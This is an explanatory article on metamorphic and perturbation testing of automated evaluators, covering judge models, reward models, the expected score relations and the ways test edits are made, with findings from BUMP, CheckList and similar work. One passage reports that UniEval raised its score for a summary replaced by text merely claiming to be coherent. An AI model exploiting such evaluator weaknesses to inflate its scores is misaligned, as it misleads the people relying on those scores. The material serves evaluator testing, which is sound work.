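# Metamorphic and perturbation testing of automated evaluators

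## What the tests are and why evaluators need them

Metamorphic and perturbation testing examines what an automated evaluator responds to. An automated evaluator is any system that scores, labels or ranks text without a person reading it. The tester makes one controlled edit to a text, runs the evaluator on both versions and compares the results. The score should fall if the edit damaged the text and stay the same if it changed only the wording, format or tone. The method comes from software engineering, where it has been used since the late 1990s to test programs whose correct output nobody can supply. Researchers in language processing began using it about twenty years later.

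### Judge models and reward models

A judge model is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between answers. The prompt names a criterion, which is the quality to be measured, such as factual accuracy or concision. The model outputs a number, a label or a verdict for one of the answers. Judge models now do many tasks that people used to do. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, report that they are used to score benchmarks, select data for fine-tuning, supply preference and reward signals for later training, and decide whether a new model or prompt is fit to deploy.

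A reward model also gives a response a score, but it gets its standard from training and not from a prompt. Its developers collect comparisons: a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response the rater chose. To turn choices into scores they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

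P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model until this probability is high for the responses that raters chose. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change none of the probabilities. A reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward for another response. The formula also leaves out the reason for a choice, so a rater who picked A because it was correct leaves the same record as one who picked it because it was nicely laid out.

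Developers use reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses and to provide the training signal in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained shifts towards whatever scores well. Flaws in a reward model do more harm in reinforcement learning. If the reward model favours polish, training will produce polished text, some of it false, and the reward model will then have to score many more polished falsehoods than its developers' test data contained.

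### What agreement with human ratings leaves open

The usual way to check an evaluator is to run it on texts that people have already rated and measure how often its ratings match theirs. A high match rate is evidence that the evaluator works, but quite different evaluators can have the same rate.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 800 of them the more accurate answer is also the better written one. An evaluator that responds only to the writing will agree with the accuracy raters 80% of the time, and so will one that checks the facts but gets one pair in five wrong. The agreement rate can't distinguish the two, though only the one that checks facts is useful for catching well-written answers that are false.

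The evidence on how closely style and substance go together in real data is more mixed than this example suggests. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) cites a correlation of 0.69 in machine translation between fluency and adequacy, which is whether the translation carries over all the information. That is high enough that translation evaluations began asking raters for a single overall score. In the other tasks the paper examined, including summarisation, dialogue and image captioning, most pairs of criteria had correlations below 0.5, and many were below 0.3.

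However, even a moderate correlation between two criteria can make an evaluator look better than it is. For image captions, Sai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between thoroughness and correctness, using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two sets of ratings put a pair of items in the same order. Ignoring ties, 0.41 means that the two orderings match on about 70% of pairs. An evaluator that measured only thoroughness, but did so perfectly, would therefore look like a passable judge of correctness.

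Fixed test sets have a further problem, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) describes for language models in general. Held-out data often have the same biases as the training data, so a shortcut that worked in training still works in the test. One model tested in the paper, which decides whether two questions are duplicates, had 91.3% accuracy on the standard dataset. But it failed 96.8% of the time on simple pairs such as "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?", which are plainly different questions.

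Agreement figures are still useful, and they can be consistent with the results of edit-based tests. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models as judges of faithfulness to a source text, once by their pass rates on such tests and once by how well they matched human labels. The two rankings were close (a rank correlation of 0.85). But a ranking doesn't show which changes to a text affect a given judge model's score. The direct way to find out is to make those changes and score the text again.

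### Testing without a known right answer

In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a given input. Testers often don't have one. In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of this "oracle problem". Either no mechanism exists for working out the correct output, or one exists but is impractical to use.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round it. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that the route it returns is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can therefore run the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the distances differ, the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the true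 distance. The method is called "metamorphic" because it derives new tests from earlier ones that appeared to pass.

In *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) give the simpler example of a hypothetical program that returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28°. A tester can't tell whether that is right without another way to calculate it. But the sine repeats every 360°, so the program must return the same value for 388° as for 28°, whatever that value is. A rule like this, which links the output for an original input to the output for an altered one, is called a metamorphic relation. The rule need not require equal outputs. Zhou and colleagues give another for the sine function, sin(−x) = −sin(x), which requires the output to change sign when the input does.

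A program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. One that returned 7 for every angle would pass the 360° test, though it would fail the sign test because 7 is not −7. A program that returned 0 for every angle would pass both. To catch that one, the tester needs a relation that requires the output to change, for example that the sine of 60° is larger than the sine of 30°. The same problem arises when testing evaluators.

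The oracle problem is, if anything, worse for graded prose than for the sine of 28°, which has a true value. Two careful raters may disagree about whether an answer deserves a 7 or an 8 out of 10, even after discussion. But they would have little trouble agreeing that replacing a correct date with a wrong one makes the answer less accurate, or that a faithful rewording leaves its accuracy unchanged. A metamorphic relation needs only these comparisons between two texts. The damaged text should score lower than the original, and the reworded text should score within a small tolerance of the original.

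Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, show such a test finding a fault in GPT-4. They gave the model the premise that a man is playing the flute into a microphone and asked whether it follows that he is playing at a concert. The model's answer was "neutral", meaning that the premise doesn't settle the matter. When they reworded both sentences and asked again, the answer changed to "entailment". The two answers can't both be right, and no one had to label either example to find the inconsistency.

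Metamorphic testing is less precise for language than for arithmetic. An angle of 388° is equivalent to one of 28° by definition, but a paraphrase is equivalent to its original only if its writer was careful. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 apparent failures by hand, only around 60% were genuine, so a tester who counts every broken relation as a fault in the evaluator will often be wrong. Most of the false alarms came from the limits of metamorphic testing on language, not from anything specific to large language models.

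### From software tests to text metrics

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, did the most to bring this approach into language processing. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like a unit test in programming. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "I didn't love the food" as negative. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the sentiment should not become more positive.

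Ribeiro and colleagues took the second and third types from metamorphic testing, and neither needs labelled data. They found that Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that switched locations and 34.6% of those that added negative phrases. In the negative-phrase tests, they counted a failure only when sentiment rose by more than 0.1. In their study with practitioners, those who had CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

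Sai and colleagues took the idea behind CheckList, which tested models that classify text, and applied it to automatic metrics that grade text. They wrote 34 edit templates for six text-generation tasks, with each template aimed at a particular criterion. One template changes numbers, such as a cricketer's birth year from 1990 to 1950, which makes the text less correct but no less fluent. Others contract "We are" to "We're" or write "2 hours" as "two hours", and these edits should lower the score little or not at all. The researchers also asked people how much they would change their own score after each edit, so that they could compare the size of the metrics' score changes as well as the direction. The metrics and the people disagreed on several of the edits.

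In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested metrics by introducing errors of a known type into human-written text. A metric fails if it does not score the damaged set worse than the clean one. The rule extends to degrees of damage, so a text with 20% cut off should score below the same text with 10% cut off. Because the test compares whole sets, a metric can pass while missing the damage in many individual texts. For this reason, later tests of judge models tend to count results pair by pair.

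He and colleagues found that MAUVE, a metric that compares a body of generated text with a body of human text, can miss damage at the start of a passage. Clean passages scored 0.961. Replacing ten consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of each passage with random ones cut the score to 0.005, but the same damage at the start cut it only to 0.949. MAUVE represents each passage by what a language model computes at the final token, and GPT-2, the default model, draws mostly on text near that token. When they used RoBERTa instead, damage at the start cut the score by 96%.

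Another of their targets, UniEval, is closer to a present-day judge model because it asks a language model a yes-or-no question about the text. They replaced the summaries with a short passage that stated only that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905.

Later work tested large language models. *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023) used both edits that preserve meaning and edits that change it. The output should stay the same after the first kind and differ after the second.

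### One answer, two edits

Take the question "When did the Suez Canal open?" and this answer:

> The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, after ten years of construction, and links the Mediterranean with the Red Sea.

The criterion is factual accuracy. A damaging edit lowers quality on the criterion and keeps style, length and format as they were. Here it can be a single change of date:

> The Suez Canal opened in November 1889, after ten years of construction, and links the Mediterranean with the Red Sea.

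A surface edit changes the wording and leaves every fact in place:

> After ten years of construction, the Suez Canal, which links the Mediterranean with the Red Sea, opened in November 1869.

Now run three imaginary evaluators on all three texts, with scores out of 10.

| Evaluator | Original | Wrong date | Reworded | Damage test | Surface test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every text a 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | fails | passes |
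| Marks down every edited text | 8 | 6 | 6 | passes | fails |
| Responds to accuracy | 8 | 4 | 8 | passes | passes |

The first evaluator is like the program that returns the same number for every angle. No surface edit can expose it, because its score never changes. A milder, realistic case is an evaluator that responds mostly to tone and layout. It would give the first two texts much the same score, since the wrong date changes neither tone nor layout.

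A metric that counts how many words an answer shares with a reference answer behaves almost exactly like the second, even though an evaluator has no access to the history of a text. If the reference is the original, every departure from it lowers the score, whether the departure is a falsehood or a synonym. A judge model could also behave this way if the tester's edits leave the prose slightly clumsy and the judge model marks down clumsiness.

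Each kind of edit exposes failures that the other can miss, so a tester needs two figures. The detection rate is the share of valid damaging edits after which the evaluator lowers its score or prefers the original. The false reaction rate is the share of valid surface edits after which the score or verdict changes by more than the tolerance. The evaluator that always gives a 7 has 0% on both, while the one that marks down every edit has 100% on both and would look perfect if a tester reported only its detection rate.

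## Deciding what the score should do after an edit

Before running any tests, the tester decides what each edit should do to the score, and the detection and false reaction rates depend on that decision. If a tester treats a damaging edit as a surface edit, an evaluator that rightly lowers its score will look oversensitive. So the tester needs to write down a metamorphic relation for each kind of edit and check that it follows from the criterion.

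### Four relations

Let S(y) be the score that evaluator S gives to answer y, with higher scores meaning better answers, and let y′ be the edited answer. The tolerance ε is the largest score change that the tester will attribute to chance. Repeated runs on the same input can show how much the score varies by chance.

Surface edits call for invariance:

|S(y′) − S(y)| ≤ ε

When an edit doesn't affect anything the criterion covers, the score should change no more than it does between repeated runs. A larger change means that the evaluator responds to something outside the criterion. This test can't detect scores that are stable but wrong, such as 9 out of 10 for both a false answer and its paraphrase. Hyun and colleagues write the relation with an equals sign, which suits labels such as "toxic" but is too strict for scores that vary from run to run. For edits that alter meaning, they require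 only that the output differ, which is too loose for scores because a score that rose after an edit made the answer worse would pass.

Damaging edits call for a directional fall:

S(y′) < S(y) − ε

A weaker version, S(y′) ≤ S(y) + ε, requires only that the score not rise by more than ε. Ribeiro and colleagues used the weak version when they added insults to tweets. One of those tweets already said "your service sucks", and a sentiment score near the bottom of its scale has little room to fall. But an evaluator that gives every text a 7 always passes the weak version, so the strict version is better wherever the original score has room to fall.

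Neither version covers the size of the fall. A judge model that takes off half a point for a missing comma and half a point for a lethal dosage error passes both tests. Sai and colleagues measure size by comparing the evaluator's change with the change in a human score h, with both scales running from 0 to 1:

s = [h(y′) − h(y)] − [S(y′) − S(y)]

If people would lower their score by 0.6 and the metric lowers its score by 0.1, then s = −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, and the negative sign means the metric under-reacted. The human figure comes from 15 annotators, who rated from 0 to 10 how much each type of edit alters a text. The comparison assumes that a tenth of a point means the same on both scales. A metric whose scores all lie between 0.8 and 1 cannot drop by 0.6, however well it ranks the texts.

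With several versions of increasing severity, y₀ (the original), y₁, y₂ and so on, the tester can require a monotone fall:

S(yᵢ₊₁) < S(yᵢ) − ε at every step

A tester can add five false dates to an answer one at a time and require the score to fall with each addition. This exposes an evaluator that lowers the score for the first false date but not for the next four, which a single damaging edit would miss. The test needs a fine enough scale, since a judge model that grades from 1 to 3 can't give five versions five different scores. On a coarse scale, the tester can instead require that the score never rise and that the last version score below the first.

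The order of severity also has to be beyond dispute. The order is safest when each version contains all the damage of the one before, as in the truncation test by He and colleagues. Comparing different kinds of damage is riskier. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 lowered its fluency score by an average of 0.20 for repeated phrases, 0.48 for passive verbs and 1.30 for inverted word order. Hu, Gao and colleagues thought this progression matched intuition. Perhaps it does, but plenty of readers would find a repetition such as "cheaper at a lower price" worse than a passive verb.

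### Why the ranking should survive when the score need not

The fourth relation, preserved ranking, involves two different answers to the same question, y and z, which both get the same edit:

S(y) > S(z) if and only if S(y′) > S(z′)

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of edited inputs for reward models, gives a reason to allow some score changes after an edit that preserves meaning. One of its edits puts ten quotation marks on each side of an answer. The meaning stays the same, but an evaluator of overall quality might reasonably take off a point because the answer now looks odd. A tester who required invariance would count that deduction as a fault.

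Suppose two answers score 8 and 6, and adding the same quotation marks around both lowers each score by a point. The answers now score 7 and 5, so the better one still leads by two. If their order reverses instead, a reasonable penalty for quotation marks can't explain it, because both answers have them. For a reward model, only the gap between the scores is meaningful.

The argument works only if the edit hurts both answers about equally, or if the difference in harm is smaller than the original gap in quality. This may not hold for one of the paper's examples, where the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark," and the worse one is a sentence naming sharks, whales and dolphins. If random typos made one animal unrecognisable in each answer, the short answer would lose half its content, but the longer one would still name two animals.

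Wu and colleagues sometimes edit the two answers differently. In their maths problems, the correct answer always appeared in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one under an "Answer" heading, so they swapped the two formats. Here the ranking should hold for a different reason, namely that the format does not affect whether the arithmetic is right.

An evaluator that prefers the worse answer both before and after the edit still passes a test that only checks whether the ranking is preserved. To catch this, the tester needs to know which answer is better, so Wu and colleagues use pairs with a known winner.

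### How the criterion changes the relation

The same edit can call for different relations under different criteria. Ludwick and Hsiao give two examples. Layout may be irrelevant to a faithfulness score but matters to a professionalism score. Adding relevant detail should lower a concision score, but it should raise a coverage score if the detail supplies something important that was missing.

Ludwick and Hsiao also measured how often a fixed list of edits suits a new criterion. They took seven tests from *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a software library that applies the same tests to any judge model, and paired each with five criteria. A panel of GPT-5.2 runs classified 25 of the 35 combinations as fitting what the evaluator was supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao's own system, SANE, derives the relations separately for each evaluator.

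Suppose a council report gives a new library's opening date, cost and opening hours. A two-paragraph summary includes the date and the cost but leaves out the hours. The table shows what five edits to the summary should do to four scores.

| Edit to the summary | Faithfulness to the report | Coverage | Concision | Professionalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 3 March to 13 March | falls | no relation | holds | holds |
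| Add the opening hours | holds | rises | falls | holds |
| Run the two paragraphs together | holds | holds | holds | falls |
| Misspell "library" as "libary" | holds | holds | holds | falls |
| Add "as far as I can tell" to the date | no relation | holds | falls | no relation |

The wrong date contradicts the report, so the faithfulness score should fall. The concision and professionalism scores should stay the same because the length and tone haven't changed. The coverage score should stay the same if the criterion only requires the summary to mention the opening date, but fall if the date must be correct. Until the criterion is clarified, the tester can't call either coverage result a failure.

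The opening hours are in the report, so adding them keeps the summary faithful and fills a gap in its coverage. The professionalism score should stay the same as long as the new sentence matches the rest in style. The concision score should fall if concision means brevity. Some people use the word to mean the absence of wasted words, in which case a useful extra sentence shouldn't lower the score.

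Merging the paragraphs changes no words, so faithfulness, coverage and concision stay the same, but the summary looks less carefully prepared. The misspelling doesn't affect those three qualities either, since any reader will recognise the word, but it also makes the summary look careless.

The hedge keeps the date, so coverage stays the same, but it adds six words with no information about the library, so concision falls slightly. Faithfulness could fall or stay the same, because the summary now sounds less certain than the report but makes no claim that the report contradicts. On professionalism, some readers would find the hedge candid and others evasive. If the fall in concision is within the tolerance, the weak version of the relation is appropriate.

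Hu and colleagues did this kind of sorting on a larger scale, with 18 edits and 11 criteria. They arranged the criteria in a tree, with broad ones such as readability above narrow ones such as simplicity. An edit should lower the scores for the criterion it targets and every broader criterion above it, and leave the other scores unchanged. For example, a spelling mistake should lower the scores for grammaticality, fluency and overall quality, but not the score for avoiding contradictions.

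They then had 40 annotators judge a sample of the edits. When the annotators had detailed definitions of the criteria, their judgements matched the expected effects 94.4% of the time, and the match was generally worse with less detail. A better definition can therefore sometimes fill a cell that has no relation, but the annotators tended to overlook repetition even when the detailed definition of fluency explicitly ruled it out. If people don't lower their scores for an edit, it's hard to justify requiring a judge model to do so.

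### Typos, length, disclaimers and added text

Published tests treat typos differently. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in a tweet and expected its sentiment to stay the same. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, count misspellings such as "Tocixity" as damage to long-form writing. Wu and colleagues introduce typos into both answers of a pair, in as many as half the words, and expect the ranking to stay the same. All three can be right because they test different things. For a vague criterion such as overall quality, Wu and colleagues' expectation is the easiest to defend, since people will disagree about how much a typo should lower a score. Whatever the criterion, numbers and names need protection from these edits, because swapping two neighbouring digits can introduce a factual error,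 such as changing 1869 to 1896.

It is harder to decide what the score should do when an edit changes an answer's length. Dev and colleagues write a longer and a shorter version of each answer with the same facts, and expect the score to stay the same. That is sensible when the judge is deciding whether a response breaks a safety policy. But they also apply the test to school students' argumentative essays, which judge models grade from 1 to 6. The longer versions add explanation, which can improve an argumentative essay, so they may deserve a higher score.

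Paraphrasing an essay raises the same doubt when the grade is for writing quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected grade to only 40% of the paraphrased essays. Dev and colleagues think the judge models did worse on essays because of the six-point scale. That may be right, but some of the paraphrases may also have deserved a different grade.

Doddapaneni and colleagues, by contrast, treat extra length as damage when an answer does more than the question explicitly asked for, because they are testing whether the evaluator checks that instructions were followed. How the score should change after text is cut also depends on the criterion. Hyun and colleagues list removing sentences among edits that preserve meaning, which may be fine for a sentiment classifier, but Hu and colleagues use the same edit to reduce informativeness.

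When an edit adds a disclaimer, it helps to ask what the reader can still do with the text. If someone adds "for educational purposes only" to instructions for making a poison, every step still works, so a harmfulness score should not change. Adding "ask a pharmacist before combining this with other medicines" to a correct dosage doesn't change its accuracy, but it might justify a higher safety score.

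When an edit adds a hedge, the right change in score depends on the facts as well as the criterion. Changing "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" to "The Suez Canal may have opened in 1869" doesn't make it false, so a score that only penalises false claims should stay the same. A score for well-judged confidence should fall, because historians don't dispute the date. If they did, the same edit should raise that score.

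Adding text can also change what a message asserts, even when every original word stays in place. Ludwick and Hsiao describe a toxicity test that starts from a neutral summary about a neighbourhood energy programme. Their system appended a sentence that contained no swear words but likened a residents' association to a daycare room. A higher toxicity score means a worse text, so the inequality reverses to S(y′) ≥ S(y) − ε.

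Adding text can sometimes make a message less toxic, so this should not be generalised to every addition. If "He is a thief" is extended to "He is a thief, according to a letter that the court found to be forged", the accusation is still there word for word, but the writer no longer makes it, and a lower score would be correct.

It is easier to predict how an edit should affect the score for code than for prose. Wu and colleagues append an incorrect program to a correct one after its final return statement. The added code can never run, so a score for correctness should stay the same. Prose has no equivalent of a return statement, so a later sentence can always take back an earlier one.

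### Single scores or pairwise choices

Some evaluators choose between two answers instead of scoring each. If an edit damages an answer, such an evaluator should choose the original over the edited version, whichever comes first. Doddapaneni and colleagues run every pair in both orders because judge models can favour an answer for its position.

When an evaluator compares an answer, y, with a surface-edited version, y′, the right verdict is a tie. If the evaluator can't declare ties, neither choice is wrong. The tester can then compare both versions with a third answer, z, and require that y beats z if and only if y′ does.

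Pairwise tests can reveal differences that a coarse scale hides. When Doddapaneni and colleagues widened a scale from 1–3 to 1–5, detection of damage improved slightly. But errors are easier to detect in a pairwise test, because the original shows what the edited answer should have said. Passing one is therefore weak evidence that the same judge model would detect the error in an answer on its own. The test should match the way the evaluator works in practice.

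Comparing the scores of the two versions is better than relying on a fixed pass mark. In another test, Doddapaneni and colleagues gave the evaluator a correct reference answer and counted a miss whenever a damaged answer got full marks. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did best, missing no more than 5% of damaged answers in any category. But it gave full marks to only 13% of answers whose edits should not have lowered the score, so its low miss rate came largely from rarely giving full marks to anything.

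### Which part of the input to edit

A judge model's input can include the grading instructions, the question, a source document and the answer. Most tests edit only the answer, which makes the result easy to interpret. If the ranking changes after the tester paraphrases both the question and the answer, as Wu and colleagues do in one test, either paraphrase could be the cause.

Editing the question tests whether the evaluator uses it. "Dolphin and shark" is a complete answer to a request for two ocean animals but an incomplete answer to a request for three, so changing "two" to "three" in the question should lower the score. Rewording the question without changing its meaning should not change the score.

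Editing the source separates faithfulness from accuracy. Suppose the source and the answer both say that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and the tester changes the source to 1889. The answer's faithfulness score should fall, but its accuracy score should stay the same. If the tester changes the date to 1889 in both, the faithfulness score should stay the same. A judge model that lowers it anyway is probably checking the answer against what it learned in training instead of the source.

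Editing the grading instructions tests whether the score depends on the criterion. An answer with a false date should lose points when the instructions ask for accuracy but not when they ask for fluency. Rewording the instructions should not change the score, as long as the meaning stays the same. Hu and colleagues described each criterion in five ways, from the bare term to a definition with a description of every score, and found that people rated the same texts differently depending on the description. Replacing a full definition with a single word therefore changes more than the wording. These tests can't be run on a standard reward model, which learned its criterion in training and takes only a prompt and a response as input.

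## Making the edits

After writing down the expected results, the tester makes the damaging and surface edits. A script can make some of them, but many need a writer, often a language model. Language models tend to change more than they are instructed to.

### Seven ways to damage an answer

| Damage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. | Howard Florey discovered penicillin in 1928. |
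| Wrong number | Water covers about 71% of the Earth's surface. | Water covers about 61% of the Earth's surface. |
| Negation | Antibiotics do not kill viruses. | Antibiotics kill viruses. |
| Omitted fact | Switch off the power at the mains, then unscrew the socket cover. | Unscrew the socket cover. |
| Wrong unit | Women trying to conceive should take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day. | Women trying to conceive should take 400 milligrams of folic acid a day. |
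| Wrong final answer | Each of the 12 boxes holds 8 eggs, and 12 × 8 = 96. Answer: 96 | Each of the 12 boxes holds 8 eggs, and 12 × 8 = 96. Answer: 86 |
| Broken instruction (the user wanted three synonyms for "quick") | Fast, rapid, swift | Fast, rapid, swift, speedy |

A false name should be of the same kind as the true one and fit the rest of the sentence. In "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928", Howard Florey is a good replacement for Fleming because he helped turn penicillin into a usable drug. Louis Pasteur would be a worse choice because he died in 1895, so the date alone would reveal the error. False numbers should also be plausible, because an evaluator that marks down "Water covers about 710% of the Earth's surface" may only be responding to the impossible percentage.

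The edit to the egg problem changes the final answer but not the working, so an evaluator could catch it by noticing that the working gives 96 and the answer is 86, without checking any arithmetic. To test whether the evaluator checks arithmetic, the tester also has to change the working to 12 × 8 = 86.

Leaving out a fact also shortens the answer, which is a problem if the evaluator rewards length. The tester can fill the gap with harmless text, such as "Find a suitable screwdriver, then unscrew the socket cover." Adding the extra synonym leaves every word in the answer correct, so that edit should lower a score for following instructions but not a score for accuracy.

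Inserting some errors takes more than one change. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a passage reporting that a company had won a trial and that its share price had risen. Reversing only the verdict would have made the passage contradict itself, so the edited version also had to turn the rise into a fall. A tester can divide damage into finer categories than the table does (Doddapaneni and colleagues use 22), but the same precautions apply.

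### Scripts, models and people

A script can replace a name with another from a list, add ten to a year or delete the word "not". It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time, and leaves an exact record of what changed. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier framework, GO FIGURE, that worked this way. It automatically located names, pronouns and verbs, swapped or negated them, and replaced adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary.

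Scripts can make bad edits because they don't account for meaning. Deleting "not" from "not only cheap but fast" gives "only cheap but fast", which is bad English and doesn't clearly change the claim. Replacing "hard" with its antonym turns "hard drive" into "soft drive". If the edited text reads badly, an evaluator can lower the score because of the prose and appear to have detected the error.

Language models write more fluently than scripts and can make kinds of errors that no script covers. They are also cheap. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each, or about an eighth of a cent per rewrite. But the tester has less control over the edits. A model may alter a sentence it should have left alone, or introduce an error so obvious that any evaluator would catch it.

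Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, paid crowd workers 50 cents per edit, about 400 times the cost of a GPT-4o rewrite, although the workers also had a news article to consult. In 16% of cases, the worker introduced a different type of error from the one requested, and the researchers had to relabel it.

### BUMP and the case for human editors

BUMP consists of 889 pairs of news summaries. One summary in each pair is the reference from a standard dataset, and the other is a copy that a worker changed as little as possible to introduce a single error. In one pair about football transfers, the worker changed "homegrown" players to "foreign" players. Ma and colleagues specified which of seven error types to use for 693 pairs and let the workers make any error they liked for the other 196.

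The error types depend partly on where the wrong detail comes from. One article reported a seizure of drugs worth more than $105 million and another of nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine. The worker changed the summary's $105 million to $250 million, which is false but uses a number from the article. Errors like this were generally harder for automatic metrics to detect than errors that introduced new material. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, scored the damaged summary lower in 78% of pairs when the detail came from outside the article, but in only 57% when it came from inside. A test that uses only made-up details will therefore overstate how well a metric detects errors.

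Ma and colleagues used people to make the edits in BUMP because existing benchmarks of machine-generated summaries couldn't show whether a metric detects errors in human-written text. Gharsallah and colleagues attribute to them a stronger reason, that model-written errors had proved systematically different from human ones, but BUMP presents that difference as a finding rather than a starting point.

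Most metrics had ROC AUC scores between 50% and 70% on BUMP, compared with 70% to 84% on a set of machine-generated summaries of articles from the same news source. ROC AUC is the chance that a metric gives a randomly chosen faithful summary a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

This doesn't show that a model told to plant an error would plant one that is easier to detect. The machine-generated summaries contained accidental mistakes, sometimes several in one summary. Each of BUMP's unfaithful summaries has a single deliberate error, and one small error may be hard to detect whoever wrote it. Ma and colleagues also found that a summarisation model assigned lower probability to the human-edited summaries than to its own. But such a model generates text that it rates as probable, so it would assign lower probability to almost any summary written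 by a person.

The examples are better evidence that people can write subtle errors. One summary said that thieves had entered a building through its "communal elevator shaft". A worker told to introduce a new entity changed this to "communal staircase". A worker given a free choice changed "communal" to "private", which a reader can reject only by reasoning that an elevator used by several businesses isn't private. Nine of the 12 metrics scored the "staircase" version below the original, but only four scored the "private" version below it. Ma and colleagues chose this example to make the point, so it doesn't show how often free choice leads to harder errors.

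BUMP also shows that a metric can do well on pairs and badly on single texts. BARTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how likely the summary is given the article, scored the damaged summary lower in 92% of the 693 pairs, but its ROC AUC on individual summaries was only 60%. Its scores varied so much from one article to another that a damaged summary of one could easily outscore a faithful summary of another.

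### Five versions of one answer

To test whether scores keep falling as errors accumulate, the tester needs several versions of each answer. Gharsallah and colleagues, at the French research institute EURECOM, built a pipeline that makes five, labelled A0 to A4. It works as follows:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference answer to make A0, keeping every fact.
2. A parser marks the phrases that carry facts, such as objects, dates, places and numbers. It skips grammatical subjects, because changing "Maria left the room" to "Bob left the room" would make the answer about someone else.
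3. A script removes from the list any phrase that shares a content word with the question. If the question is why the sky is blue, the answer has to go on talking about a blue sky.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the pipeline keeps a set share of them, for example the top 80%.
5. The pipeline sorts these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor ones.
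6. A language model replaces the phrases in one group with plausible falsehoods to make A1. It then changes another group in A1 to make A2, and continues in this way to A4. The prompt asks for like-for-like swaps, such as one gas for another, and marks the facts that must stay as they are.

One of the questions asks when Korea separated into North and South. In A0, the division came after World War II, at the end of a 35-year Japanese occupation in 1945, with the dividing line at the 38th parallel. A1 changes the occupation to 25 years and the line to the 36th parallel. A2 changes the "end" of the occupation to a "shifting" of it. A3 changes 1945 to 1950 and has the two superpowers taking "influence" of separate areas instead of control. A4 moves the division to after World War I.

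Each version keeps all the errors of the one before, so the order is indisputable. But the prose gets worse along with the facts, with poor English such as "a shifting of" an occupation and "took influence of" an area. An evaluator that responded only to fluency might also score these versions in roughly the right order.

The steps also affect the answer unevenly. The question about Korea asks for a date, and the date doesn't change until A3. Another question asks who breaks a tie in the US Senate. All five versions correctly give the vice president, although A4 gets much else wrong. A judge model whose criterion was whether the question is answered correctly would be justified in giving all five the same score. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't know how common it is.

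To check the pipeline, human experts wrote the same five levels for 20 questions. Two evaluators then compared the expert and pipeline versions at each level, without knowing which was which. They could choose the version that better matched the intended amount of error, accept both, or reject both. The paper counts 85% of the 100 comparisons as ties.

For the 80 comparisons that involved errors (A1 to A4), Gharsallah and colleagues scored a preference for the pipeline as +1 and a preference for the expert as −1. The mean was 0.125 with a lower confidence limit of 0.025, above the −0.1 they had set as the worst acceptable result. This is decent evidence that the pipeline does about as well as experts. But some comparisons counted as ties even though one of the two evaluators had a preference. Both evaluators declined to pick a side in only 34 of the 80 comparisons. Their agreement was also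 barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.113, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Gharsallah and colleagues then ran the pipeline on 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, producing 500 answers. Six judge models graded each answer from 1 to 5 with access to a reference answer. As an alternative, the team checked the answers claim by claim with a metric from RAGAS, a widely used set of evaluation metrics. The metric uses a language model to split the answer and the reference into individual claims, then measures how well the two sets match. The researchers also tried a cheaper variant in which a small classifier does the matching.

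| Method | Pearson correlation with error level | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six judge models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting by Gemma 3 12B, plus classifier | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim splitting by Llama 3.3 70B, plus classifier | −0.83 | −0.94 |

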